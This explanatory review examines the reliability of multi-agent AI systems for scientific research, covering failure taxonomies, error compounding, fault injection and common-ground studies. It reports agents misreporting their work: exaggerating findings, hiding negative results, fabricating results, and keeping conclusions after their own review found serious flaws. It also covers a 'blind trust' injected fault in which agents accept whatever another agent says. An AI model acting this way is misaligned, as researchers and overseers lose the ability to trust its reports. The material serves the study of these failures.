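# Can multi-agent AI systems for scientific research coordinate reliably?

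## What multi-agent research systems are, and what reliable coordination means

A multi-agent research system is a group of AI agents that divide a scientific task and exchange messages, summaries, code and data. An agent is a language model that repeatedly reads its input, reasons about what to do next, uses a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and acts on the result. The AI company Anthropic used much the same definition for its own research product in June 2025.

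Several such systems now attempt whole research projects. *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes three of them. Agent Laboratory assigns specialised agents to the phases of a project. Google's Co-Scientist generates, debates and ranks hypotheses. AutoScientists uses decentralised teams that organise themselves around new experimental evidence.

### The parts of a system

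In a hypothetical study, a laboratory wants to know whether adding a certain salt to the electrolyte lengthens the life of a sodium battery. A search agent reads the published papers and writes a two-page summary. An experiment agent reads the summary, plans a test and writes the script for an automated charging rig. An analysis agent takes the rig's data file, fits curves of capacity loss and draws figures. A writing agent turns the figures and notes into a report.

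Each agent works from its context, the text it can read at a given moment, and the context window is the maximum size of that text. The search agent may have read sixty papers, but the experiment agent has only the two-page summary. A handoff is the point where one agent continues from a message, summary or file that another has written. Artifacts are the saved products of the work (the summary, the script, the data file and the figures).

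Now suppose that the salt helps only above 40 °C and that the summary omits the temperature. The experiment agent tests at room temperature, the analysis agent correctly finds no effect, and the writing agent reports that the salt does not work. That conclusion is false because of the omission, even though all three agents did their own work competently.

Many systems have an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A system's topology is the pattern of who can send information to whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four topologies.

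| Topology | Who can send information to whom | In the battery study |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to a final collecting step and nothing to its peers | Three agents search the literature separately; a program joins their lists |
| Centralised | An orchestrator exchanges messages with every agent; the agents have no direct contact | The orchestrator gives each search agent a set of journals and checks what comes back |
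| Decentralised | Every agent can write to every other | The search agents compare findings over several rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct links | The orchestrator assigns the work; the experiment and analysis agents settle the data format between them |

In a fully decentralised team, the number of pairs of agents to keep informed grows quickly with team size, from ten with five agents to 190 with twenty.

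### Why researchers divide the work

One agent could in principle do the whole battery study. The most obvious reason to use several is speed. In Anthropic's Claude Research, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent analyses the question, devises a strategy and launches subagents that search in parallel. Another reason is that each agent's context is limited. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic describes search as a form of compression, in which subagents work through a large body of material in their own context windows. In the battery study, the lead agent would then never have to hold all sixty papers in its context at once.

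Separate agents can also have their own roles, instructions and tools, so that the analysis agent has statistical software but no control over the rig. They can give second opinions on each other's work too. *Collective Intelligence* (2025), a review of multi-agent systems for science, argues that critics will search more thoroughly for a hypothesis's weak points if they are separate from the agent that proposed it.

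Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps the full history of the work in one place, whereas a team has to compress that history into messages and loses some of it. *Collective Intelligence* adds that when knowledge is spread across agents, none may have enough context to notice an error that spans two areas. In the battery study, only an agent with both the original papers and the test plan could have spotted the wrong temperature.

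### Communication and coordination

Coordination means deciding which agent acts next, on what task and with which information, and whether to accept the result. It is different from communication, which is what agents tell each other. For example, the search agent's summary is communication, while the decisions to stop searching, start the experiment and accept its data are coordination. A system can be good at one and bad at the other.

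Liu and colleagues tested the effects of letting agents exchange messages and letting them choose which agent acts next. They ran three existing AI-scientist systems on research tasks drawn from published papers, keeping the agents, models and tools fixed. In EvoScientist, adding a message channel without changing the order of agents lowered the mean score on ten tasks from 16.0 to 12.1. When the current agent could also choose its successor, the mean rose to 18.5. Both changes raised the mean scores of the other two systems. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each task was run only once, but adding messages is clearly different from improving decisions.

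A coordination failure is a fault that arises between agents, such as when a message omits or garbles information, two agents do the same job, or a result is accepted because no agent was assigned to check it. An agent's own mistake arises inside one context, as when the analysis agent has the right data file but misreads its units. In practice, a failed step can be treated as the agent's own mistake if a careful agent could have got it right with the same input, and as a handoff failure if the input lacked what the step needed.

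By that standard, most failures start with a single agent. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to the earliest fault that led to the failure. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42%, fabricated facts or results for 26%, and coordination faults for 8%. The shares are rough because the tasks were mostly web questions, with some programming and no scientific research, and because a language model labelled the faults and no human checked its labels.

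Coordination still matters. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Wang and colleagues found that, typically, one agent formed a false belief and passed it on in a message, and another agent acted on it.

### Three tests of reliability

A team of agents coordinates reliably if it passes three tests.

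A team reaches parity if it does at least as well as one agent that has all the information. A fair comparison gives both the same amount of computing, because a team that uses five times as much may win for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues therefore gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, and found that teams did much better on some tasks and much worse on others. Their models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of their six benchmarks is a research project. When the material is too large for one context window, the team should be compared with a single agent that can look up any part of it.

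Repeatability means the team still meets this standard when it runs the same task again. Containment means the team detects its errors, or at least stops them before they reach the final result.

These tests overlap with a broader scheme that Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Drawing on aviation and nuclear engineering, they divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two general benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The models handled injected tool failures well, but many remained sensitive to rewording of the instructions. Although the tests used single agents, this sensitivity is a concern for teams because almost every handoff rewords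 the task.

A system can have a high average score and still give inconsistent results from run to run. Suppose two teams each average 80% on a hundred tasks. The first solves the same 80 tasks every time, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Over five attempts, the first team solves 80 tasks all five times, and the second solves about 33 all five times. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate over repeated runs, and averaging the results over all tasks. The value is 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. The first team scores 1 and the second 0.36.

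Real models differ in the same way. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 software-interface tasks. The models all scored between 85% and 92% when one success in five was enough, but between 42% and 86% when all five attempts had to succeed.

Agents doing research tasks show similar variation between runs. On real microscopy-analysis tasks in *BIABench* (2026), the scores of three attempts by the same agent at the same task differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of cases. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), research agents judged three times whether simulated market data contained a predictable pattern. With the models Opus, Sol and Terra, all three verdicts matched on 70% to 85% of the datasets. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, they matched on 45% of the datasets with no pattern and 15% of those with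 a weak one. The variation can start at the planning stage. In *Discovering Models for Experimental Quantum Systems with Agentic AI* (2026), a planning agent wrote 30 research plans from the same brief. The plans overlapped substantially but differed in the candidate models and analysis methods they proposed.

An average success rate also doesn't show how well a team contains its failures. Two teams may both be right nine times in ten, but in the tenth case one may stop and flag a problem while the other confidently reports a false finding. Current models tend to deliver a result rather than stop. Wan and colleagues counted 219 failed runs on the 20-part tasks that at least one model could solve. The agents had tools for asking a question or reporting that they could not continue, but used them in only seven of those runs.

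### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose the battery study takes 20 steps, each of which needs the one before it to be right. If each step succeeds with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The study's chance of finishing without error is then 82% if each step succeeds 99% of the time (0.99²⁰), and 36% if each succeeds 95% of the time (0.95²⁰). That chance falls below one half after 69 steps at the 99% rate and after 14 steps at the 95% rate.

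*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) explains that this calculation assumes each step has the same accuracy, regardless of the steps before it, and that the agent never repairs an error. The paper also shows that the assumption of constant, independent accuracy fails. In a simple task, models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. When the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell, and it fell further the more errors they planted. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start. Earlier errors did not reduce accuracy in this way for models that reasoned at length before answering. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

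Real chains can also do much better than the formula. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks in the benchmark by Wan and colleagues. At that rate, the formula predicts about 35% success on a chain of twenty, but the model achieved 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checked only the final subtask and the earlier ones it depended on. The rest probably comes from errors clustering, since a model that handles the early parts of a task tends to handle the later ones.

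*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that positively correlated errors make long tasks far more likely to fail. It infers this correlation from its finding that reliability falls faster with task length than the formula allows. The inference is doubtful, because correlation can raise the share of runs that succeed. If half of all runs are perfect and the other half succeed 90% of the time per step, the average step succeeds 95% of the time, but 56% of runs complete all 20 steps, compared with 36% if errors were independent. The faster decline is easier to explain by an error rate that rises as the run gets longer, which is what Sinha and colleagues observed.

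Agents can repair some errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps on two tool-use benchmarks. Repair at that rate would raise the 36% in the example to only about 44%. Better recovery would make a large difference. In a model with invented but plausible rates, Wang and colleagues assume that a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and that a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps without repair, compared with about 60% when errors have a 25% chance of being repaired at each step.

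*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, therefore treats the formula as a useful baseline, not an established law. It adds that long runs tend to either end well or derail completely, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

### Why research tolerates few errors

A false scientific result can look finished, whereas much software fails visibly, for example by crashing. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that code may run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm. In *BIABench*, an expert cell biologist scored how agents carried out their analyses and gave 0.74 to 0.82 to five runs whose results scored below 0.1.

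Reviewers of a written report face the same difficulty. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents with different personas analysed the same data. The agents reached different and often opposite conclusions, yet 86% of their reports passed a methodological review by AI and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts. Some of that is legitimate disagreement about method, but someone who read only one of the reports would not know that another analysis had reached the opposite conclusion. Access to the underlying work helps. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues in which checks for hidden flaws in AI-written papers were right 53.7% of the time with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the workflow artifacts. Guessing would be right half the time if flawed and sound papers were equally common, as the description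 of the dataset as balanced suggests.

Feedback in research is also slow. A wrong software call returns an error message within a second, but a battery test may take months of charging before anyone learns that it ran at the wrong temperature. Other work continues in the meantime. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes how one AI system can cite another's untested claim as prior evidence. The claim then reappears as a confirmation, so the literature seems to contain a replication even though no one has run a second experiment.

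## How these systems fail

Researchers mostly learn how multi-agent systems fail by reading traces. A trace is the complete log of a run, with every message, tool call and result in order. Labellers note what went wrong in each trace and assign each fault to a category from an agreed list, or taxonomy. Experts usually build this list from earlier traces. They read a first batch without fixed categories, group similar faults, and revise the groups until they find no new kinds of fault in new traces.

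Two labellers can disagree about whether an agent ignored a message or misunderstood it. Researchers measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of cases on which the labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 94% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.88. Expert labelling is slow and expensive, so researchers often check a language model's labels against the experts' on a sample and then let the model label the rest.

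*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses risk analysis to identify six ways in which a team of agents under one organisation's control can fail, but does not count how often each occurs. Someone reading a trace could easily miss some of these failures. For example, agents built on similar models may all make the same mistake on the same input, which looks like agreement in the trace.

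### Failures in general-purpose teams

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known catalogue of failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The paper's third and latest version covers 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks: MetaGPT, ChatDev, HyperAgent, AppWorld, AG2, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Agreement among the experts who developed the taxonomy reached a kappa of 0.88, and a language model then labelled traces at scale. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the model's labels matched the experts' 94% of the time and that the frameworks failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks.

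The tasks were programming, mathematics and general assistance, and none involved scientific research. The models came from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama families, which date from 2023 to early 2025 and are now several generations old.

MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. The percentages are shares of all the labels assigned, not shares of runs.

System design issues make up 44.2% of labels. The most common is repeating completed steps (15.7%). Agents also fail to recognise when the task should end (12.4%), disobey the task's requirements (11.8%), lose earlier parts of the conversation (2.8%) or step outside their assigned role (1.5%).

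Verification failures make up 23.5% of the total. Agents check a result incorrectly (9.1%), check it only partly or not at all (8.2%), or stop before the work is finished (6.2%).

The remaining 32.4% are inter-agent misalignment. The battery study from the previous section can illustrate all six modes.

| Misalignment mode | Share of all labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | The experiment and analysis agents agree on a file format. Halfway through the work, the experiment agent starts the discussion again from nothing. |
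| Failure to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The literature summary gives no temperature, and the experiment agent picks 20 °C without asking. |
| Task derailment | 7.4% | The agents set out to measure battery life and end up comparing charging speeds. |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | The search agent knows that the salt works only above 40 °C but leaves this out of its summary. |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The analysis agent warns that two cells were faulty, and the writing agent includes their results anyway. |
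| Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% | The experiment agent reasons that it should test at 45 °C, then writes a script that sets 25 °C. |

Mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its actions make up about two fifths of this group, and they happen inside a single agent. A lone agent can also restart a conversation, wander off its task or fail to ask its user a question. Only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input require a second agent, and together they make up less than 3% of labels. That may be an undercount, because a labeller can spot withheld information only if the trace shows that the agent had it. Still, the group includes far fewer failures between agents than a reader would expect from its name. Wang and colleagues similarly found that coordination faults started only 8% of the failures they traced.

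Published MAST figures differ because the MAST paper changed between versions. An earlier version, based on just over 200 traces, put 41.77% of failures under "specification issues", 36.94% under inter-agent misalignment and 21.30% under verification. Later papers, including *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), still use those numbers.

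### Failures in research runs

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied failures in research itself. They turned published papers from seven scientific fields into 100 tasks. In each task, the agent learns what was known and what remained unresolved, but doesn't see the paper's method or findings. Thirty tasks have a measurable target, such as beating a published score, and the other seventy are open-ended. The agent has to form a hypothesis, search the literature, write and run code, analyse the results, write a report and review its own work. All the experiments run on a computer.

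Eight combinations of a model and a harness each attempted every task once. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are much newer than those in MAST, although stronger models have appeared since. The 800 runs averaged 92 steps.

The researchers used these runs to derive the AutoResearch Failure Taxonomy (ARFT), which has 45 failure patterns. In the most common pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down, and still delivered the same conclusion. In 78.1% of runs the agent exaggerated its findings and hid negative results, and in 77.5% its conclusions did not follow from its method. Engineering problems, such as crashes and corrupted files, accounted for only 7.9% of all faults.

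In one run, an agent tested whether a simple model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. The simple model did 22.4% better, but only because the neural network had barely learned anything. The network explained less than 8% of the variation in the data, whereas the agent had noted that more than 60% was typical. In its review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it didn't retrain the network or change the abstract, which opened with the 22.4% figure.

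Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack what they call a metacognitive loop. Agents do not reliably check what they produced against what they found, revise the work when the two disagree, or question whether their method was sound. An agent's own files often contain the evidence against a false claim, so comparing the claim with the files would reveal the error.

Each run used a single agent, so all 45 patterns can occur without a team, and ARFT does not measure failures between agents. However, several patterns arise where one stage of research depends on another, and in a team, different agents may handle those stages.

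| ARFT pattern | Share of runs | The same fault in a team |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant knowledge never reaches the experimental design | 33.9% | The experiment agent does not use what the search agent found |
| The code differs from the stated method | 72.1% | The experiment agent does not carry out the plan it received |
| Claims in the report have no basis in the code or logs | 60.5% | The writing agent reports work that no other agent did |
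| The review identifies a serious flaw and the conclusion stays the same | 82.5% | A reviewing agent's objection does not stop the report |
| A small early error spreads through later stages | 23.8% | Later agents build on an earlier agent's mistake |

The last pattern can be hard to spot. In a weather-forecasting task, Qwen3.7-Max corrected half of a faulty formula and missed the other half, so every absolute error it reported was about 41% too large. This included the main result of 37.9 metres, which should have been 26.9. The comparisons between forecasting models were still correct, so nothing in the report looked odd.

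Other ARFT patterns belong to a single stage. They include misusing statistics (51.9% of runs), leaving out strong baselines (46.8%) and designing a hypothesis that cannot fail (44.6%). Dividing the work would not prevent these faults unless another agent checked for them.

The percentages are probably too high, because the model that labelled the runs had a quota of issues and would tend to find enough to fill it. The model, Claude Opus 5, inspected the code, data and logs as well as the report. On 50 runs it agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for a model that read only the transcript in one pass. But it was told to find 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, or fewer for very limited runs. A program rejected analyses with fewer issues than its minimum, and the next attempt had to contain at least five more. The ranking of the patterns is therefore more trustworthy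 than their exact frequencies.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution tries to determine which of a run's faults caused it to fail, identifying the responsible agent and the step at which that agent went wrong. Most researchers look for what *DCFA* (2026) calls the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction could have turned the failure into a success. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead looks for the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails.

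The agent at fault can differ between these definitions. In the battery study, the decisive error is the search agent's omission of the temperature. The experiment agent could still ask for the temperature or check the original papers, so failure becomes inevitable only when the team loses its last chance to notice the omission, perhaps when the writing agent submits the report.

Even a single definition may allow several correct answers. If the experiment agent should have asked about the temperature, correcting either agent would have saved the study. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that more than one combination of agent and step can meet the definition. *ASCon* (2026) allows for this by naming every faulty agent, its faulty steps and the type of failure.

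Researchers score these methods by step accuracy and agent accuracy, as defined in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which the method picks the exact step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks the right agent, which is easier because one agent may take many steps in a run.

The usual test set for tracing failures to an agent and a step is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes it as 184 failed runs by teams of agents using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with one decisive step labelled in each run. Zhang and colleagues' best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and their best accuracy in identifying the step was 14.2%.

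The simplest method gives a language model the whole trace and asks it where things went wrong. According to *DCFA*, such methods often give shallow answers and do worse on long traces, which is a serious drawback for research. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) instead scores the steps with a lightweight model that generates no text. It finds the failing step in Who&When more accurately than methods based on large language models, and takes 79% less time than the fastest of them. However, results on Who&When are weak evidence of how well any method would work on research runs by current models.

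### Causing faults on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork through fault injection, which means deliberately introducing an error, such as a lost message or a wrong instruction, and observing what follows. Engineers have long used it to test other computer systems. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a working system.

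A researcher can also run the battery study normally, then run it again after deleting the temperature from the search agent's summary. If the two versions differ consistently over repeated runs, the deletion is the likely reason. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can interfere with messages between agents and with calls to the model or other tools. It records matching traces of the normal and altered runs, but users still have to compare them by hand.

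MAS-FIRE, released in February 2026, applies fault injection more systematically. Meiklejohn describes its 15 types of fault. Eight occur within an agent, such as memory loss and invented facts, and seven occur between agents, such as unclear roles, conflicting instructions and messages that circulate endlessly. The researchers create these faults by changing an agent's prompt, rewriting its response or redirecting its messages.

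One study tested three systems, MetaGPT, Table-Critic and CAMEL, with the models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Systems that passed work along a single line were very vulnerable, while those that revised earlier work were much more resilient, with robustness scores of 79% to 91%. A shared pool of messages helped agents recover from memory faults.

The most surprising result came from a fault called blind trust, in which one agent is instructed to accept whatever another agent says. GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness under this fault and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.6%, even though GPT-5 is generally the stronger model. Meiklejohn attributes this to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly, including bad ones. That is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it, and both are now more than a year old. In the battery study, an experiment agent instructed this way would have no reason to question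 a summary that omitted the temperature.

Fault injection cannot show how common a fault is. For example, blind trust may be disastrous when researchers write it into a prompt but rare in teams whose designers avoid such prompts.

### Whether better models would fix most failures

System design and inter-agent misalignment together account for about 77% of the labels in the latest version of MAST. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that improving the underlying models will not be enough to fix all these failures, but the labels cannot establish this. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports the conjecture as a finding, then argues for redundancy and consensus instead of more capable agents.

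A label describes what went wrong, but the same fault can have several remedies. *MASLab* (2025) examined failures in AgentVerse, a system that prompts a model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. With the small model Qwen-2.5-14B, formatting errors caused 53% of failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 57% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. A labeller could reasonably call this a design fault, because more forgiving software would have accepted the output, but a model that followed the format would also have avoided the errors. Similarly, MAST classes step repetition, its most common failure mode, as a system design issue, but a better model might avoid repeating steps.

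Label shares are also a poor guide to how many runs a remedy would save. A run may contain several faults, so it can still fail after one is fixed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which catalogues failures in debates between agents, allows several labels per run for this reason. Some faults do no lasting harm, and Cemri and colleagues found MAST labels in successful runs too.

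A different choice of frameworks could also change the share of failures in each category. For instance, agents in a system with no fixed roles have no roles to disobey. MAST includes the same frameworks running with different models, which is a more useful comparison, but all of those models date from early 2025 or before.

Cemri and colleagues also tested a design that added a check against the task's overall goal, which raised the success rate by 15.6 percentage points. That is five more successes on their set of 32 tasks, so chance may explain part of the gain. Even a larger gain would show only that better design helps, without ruling out that better models might also help.

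Fei and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that the main weakness is in the models, because the same patterns recur in all eight combinations of model and harness. This inference is also weak, because six of the eight combinations used the same harness, Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. The quota for issues may also make the models look more alike than they are.

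A better test would vary the model and the team's design one at a time. Until someone does this on research tasks, the evidence is mixed. Fei and colleagues found invented results in three of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max, so some failures seem to depend heavily on the model. The blind-trust result suggests that a stronger model can also do worse when its instructions are bad. No model can use a temperature it never received, although a better one might notice the gap and ask.

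## Common ground between agents

An agent needs some idea of what the other agents know before it can ask for a missing fact. Common ground is what all the agents in a team know and can rely on each other to know. In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how people build common ground, a process they call grounding. In their account, a statement becomes common ground only when speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood it well enough for their current purpose. Both need evidence for this, such as a relevant reply, a paraphrase or a fitting action.

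By this standard, the arrival of a message in another agent's context is very little evidence of common ground. A reply of "understood" is also weak evidence, because a language model can produce it whether or not it goes on to use the message. A corrected calculation that includes the new fact is much stronger evidence.

### Knowing a fact and knowing that others know it

Suppose the battery study also has a preparation agent, which mixes the electrolyte in batches and keeps a log. The log shows that water contaminated batch 7. The analysis agent finds that six cells containing the salt lost capacity early, and it is about to conclude that the salt shortens battery life. All six cells contain electrolyte from batch 7. The analysis agent can see the batch numbers but has no information suggesting that they matter, and the preparation agent has not been told that those cells are being used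 to evaluate the salt.

Logicians call this distributed knowledge. The team could explain the early failures by pooling what its members know, but no single agent can. If both agents separately learn the full explanation, neither knows that the other has it. Each may then leave the other to exclude the six cells, so the cells stay in the analysis. The agents can avoid this if each also knows what the other knows.

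E(p) means that every agent knows the fact p. E(E(p)) means that every agent knows that every agent knows p, and E(E(E(p))) adds another level. Common knowledge of p requires all the levels, which continue indefinitely.

Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990), use a thought experiment to explain why common knowledge is so hard to reach. Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy and can win only by attacking together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. Even if it arrives, A doesn't know that it did, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of messages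 can establish it.

No plan can guarantee that the generals attack together or not at all, unless they would attack without any messages. Suppose a plan leads to an attack after five delivered messages. The general who sent the fifth cannot tell whether it arrived, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the fifth message is lost, because otherwise the sender would attack alone. Four messages are therefore enough. The same reasoning applies to the fourth message, then the third, until none are needed.

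Practical work can tolerate a small risk that a message is lost. If each messenger has a 90% chance of getting through, sending three gives a 99.9% chance that at least one arrives. A research team can also arrange its work so that a lost message causes a delay instead of an error. For example, the writing agent can hold the report until the analysis agent has replied about batch 7. Inside one software system, most messages arrive, so the greater doubt is whether the receiving agent understood and used them, which is the problem Clark and Brennan described.

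### The collaboration tax

Poor common ground has a measurable cost. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave 11 models 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and meeting schedules. They chose puzzles that one agent can usually solve alone, then split each puzzle into two halves, neither of which contained the answer. Two copies of a model received one half each and exchanged messages until one of them submitted an answer. The collaboration tax is the difference between the two scores:

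tax = (score of one agent with the whole puzzle) − (score of two agents with half each)

Scores range from 0 to 1, and each is an average over 50 runs. The researchers also gave one agent both halves as separate documents to test whether the models could combine them at all.

| Puzzle type | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, two separate halves | Two agents, half each | Average share of the solo score lost in pairs |
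|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, such as mazes | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 44% |
| Relational, such as family trees | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 24% |
| Constraint puzzles, such as schedules | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 15% |

A single agent lost little when it merged the halves itself. Between 80% and 86% of the loss arose only when two agents had to merge them by talking. The loss was largest on spatial puzzles in every model, probably because one wrong step makes the rest of a path wrong and because two agents can number the same grid differently.

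The tax fell steadily as models became more capable, with the weakest losing about half of their solo score. Two strong models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had a negative tax on constraint puzzles, meaning that pairs beat the single agent. This is possible because the single agent may use the facts badly even when it has all of them.

Sun and colleagues trace the failures to four stages of conversation. They wrote an instruction to repair each stage and added all four to the agents' prompts.

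| Stage | What the agents should do | A failure from the study | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Use only facts that come from one of the two halves | Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns and reported walls that did not exist | Give the source of every factual claim |
| Querying | Ask the partner for specific missing facts | Two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues, asked for none, and got one cell in twelve right | Ask one specific question in the second message |
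| Integrating | Write down the combined facts before answering | Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move in a maze and stopped | Begin any proposed answer with the combined state of both halves |
| Re-deriving | Recalculate the partner's answer before accepting it | DeepSeek-V4-Pro mapped a wall, planned a route through it, and ended the conversation before its partner could check | Show the recalculation before anyone submits |

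About two thirds of failed conversations broke down at two or more stages. The four instructions together recovered 38% (±14 percentage points) of the loss. They recovered the most on constraint puzzles (53%) and the least on spatial ones (27%). Conversations took fewer turns, but the agents wrote more text overall.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. The average gain was 0.079 in the main results but only 0.037 in a separate comparison of 31 puzzles, where the score rose from 0.402 to 0.439. That starting score is also well below the average of about 0.6 for pairs across all 11 models, which suggests that the researchers tested the instructions mostly on weaker models.

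### Hidden profiles

The agents in these puzzles know that a partner has the other half, but the two agents in the contamination example do not know that they hold related facts, which makes their problem harder. Psychologists have used the hidden-profile test to study the same difficulty in people since the 1980s. Everyone in a group receives some shared facts that favour a wrong answer, and each member also receives private facts. The group can find the right answer only by pooling the private facts, but nobody knows in advance which facts are private.

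*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapted the test for AI agents as HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town's residents. The shared facts favour West City and East Town, which have supplies and shelter, over North Hill, where a mudslide blocks the walking trails. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the driveway to North Hill.

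On HiddenBench, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion across 15 models, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The researchers kept most of the tasks because GPT-4.1 solved them with full information but failed with partial information, so HiddenBench is harder than a typical team decision. They also tested people on three of the tasks. Human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, and people with all the facts were right 60.4% of the time. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 23.3% and 73.3%.

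Longer discussions did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds and worse with 20. Larger groups also gained less from discussion. It raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the largest groups worked on only five tasks.

Li and colleagues then forced every agent to reveal all its facts in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could reason from the facts well enough but had not brought them up. Telling the agents to share everything was much less effective. GPT-4.1 reached 46.7% on the three tasks where the researchers tried this.

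One possible explanation is that agents have a poor model of what others know. Ishfaq and Melo (*ToMAS*, 2026) tested how often this explains failures that the MAST taxonomy labels inter-agent misalignment. They tried to turn each failure into a clear question about what another agent knew or believed, and what the first agent should therefore have done. In one failure that fit this form, a coding agent believed a scheduling field accepted hours and minutes, though it accepts only a whole hour, and the testing agent did not check for this misunderstanding.

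Only 39 of the 242 traces Ishfaq and Melo examined produced such a question, so misjudging another agent's knowledge may explain a minority of these failures. This estimate is rough because 217 of the traces came from a single framework, MetaGPT, and the models are several generations old. Ishfaq and Melo also tried to train a small model on the 39 questions, but the training barely changed the model, so the result doesn't show whether agents can learn this skill.

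### Having the facts and failing to combine them

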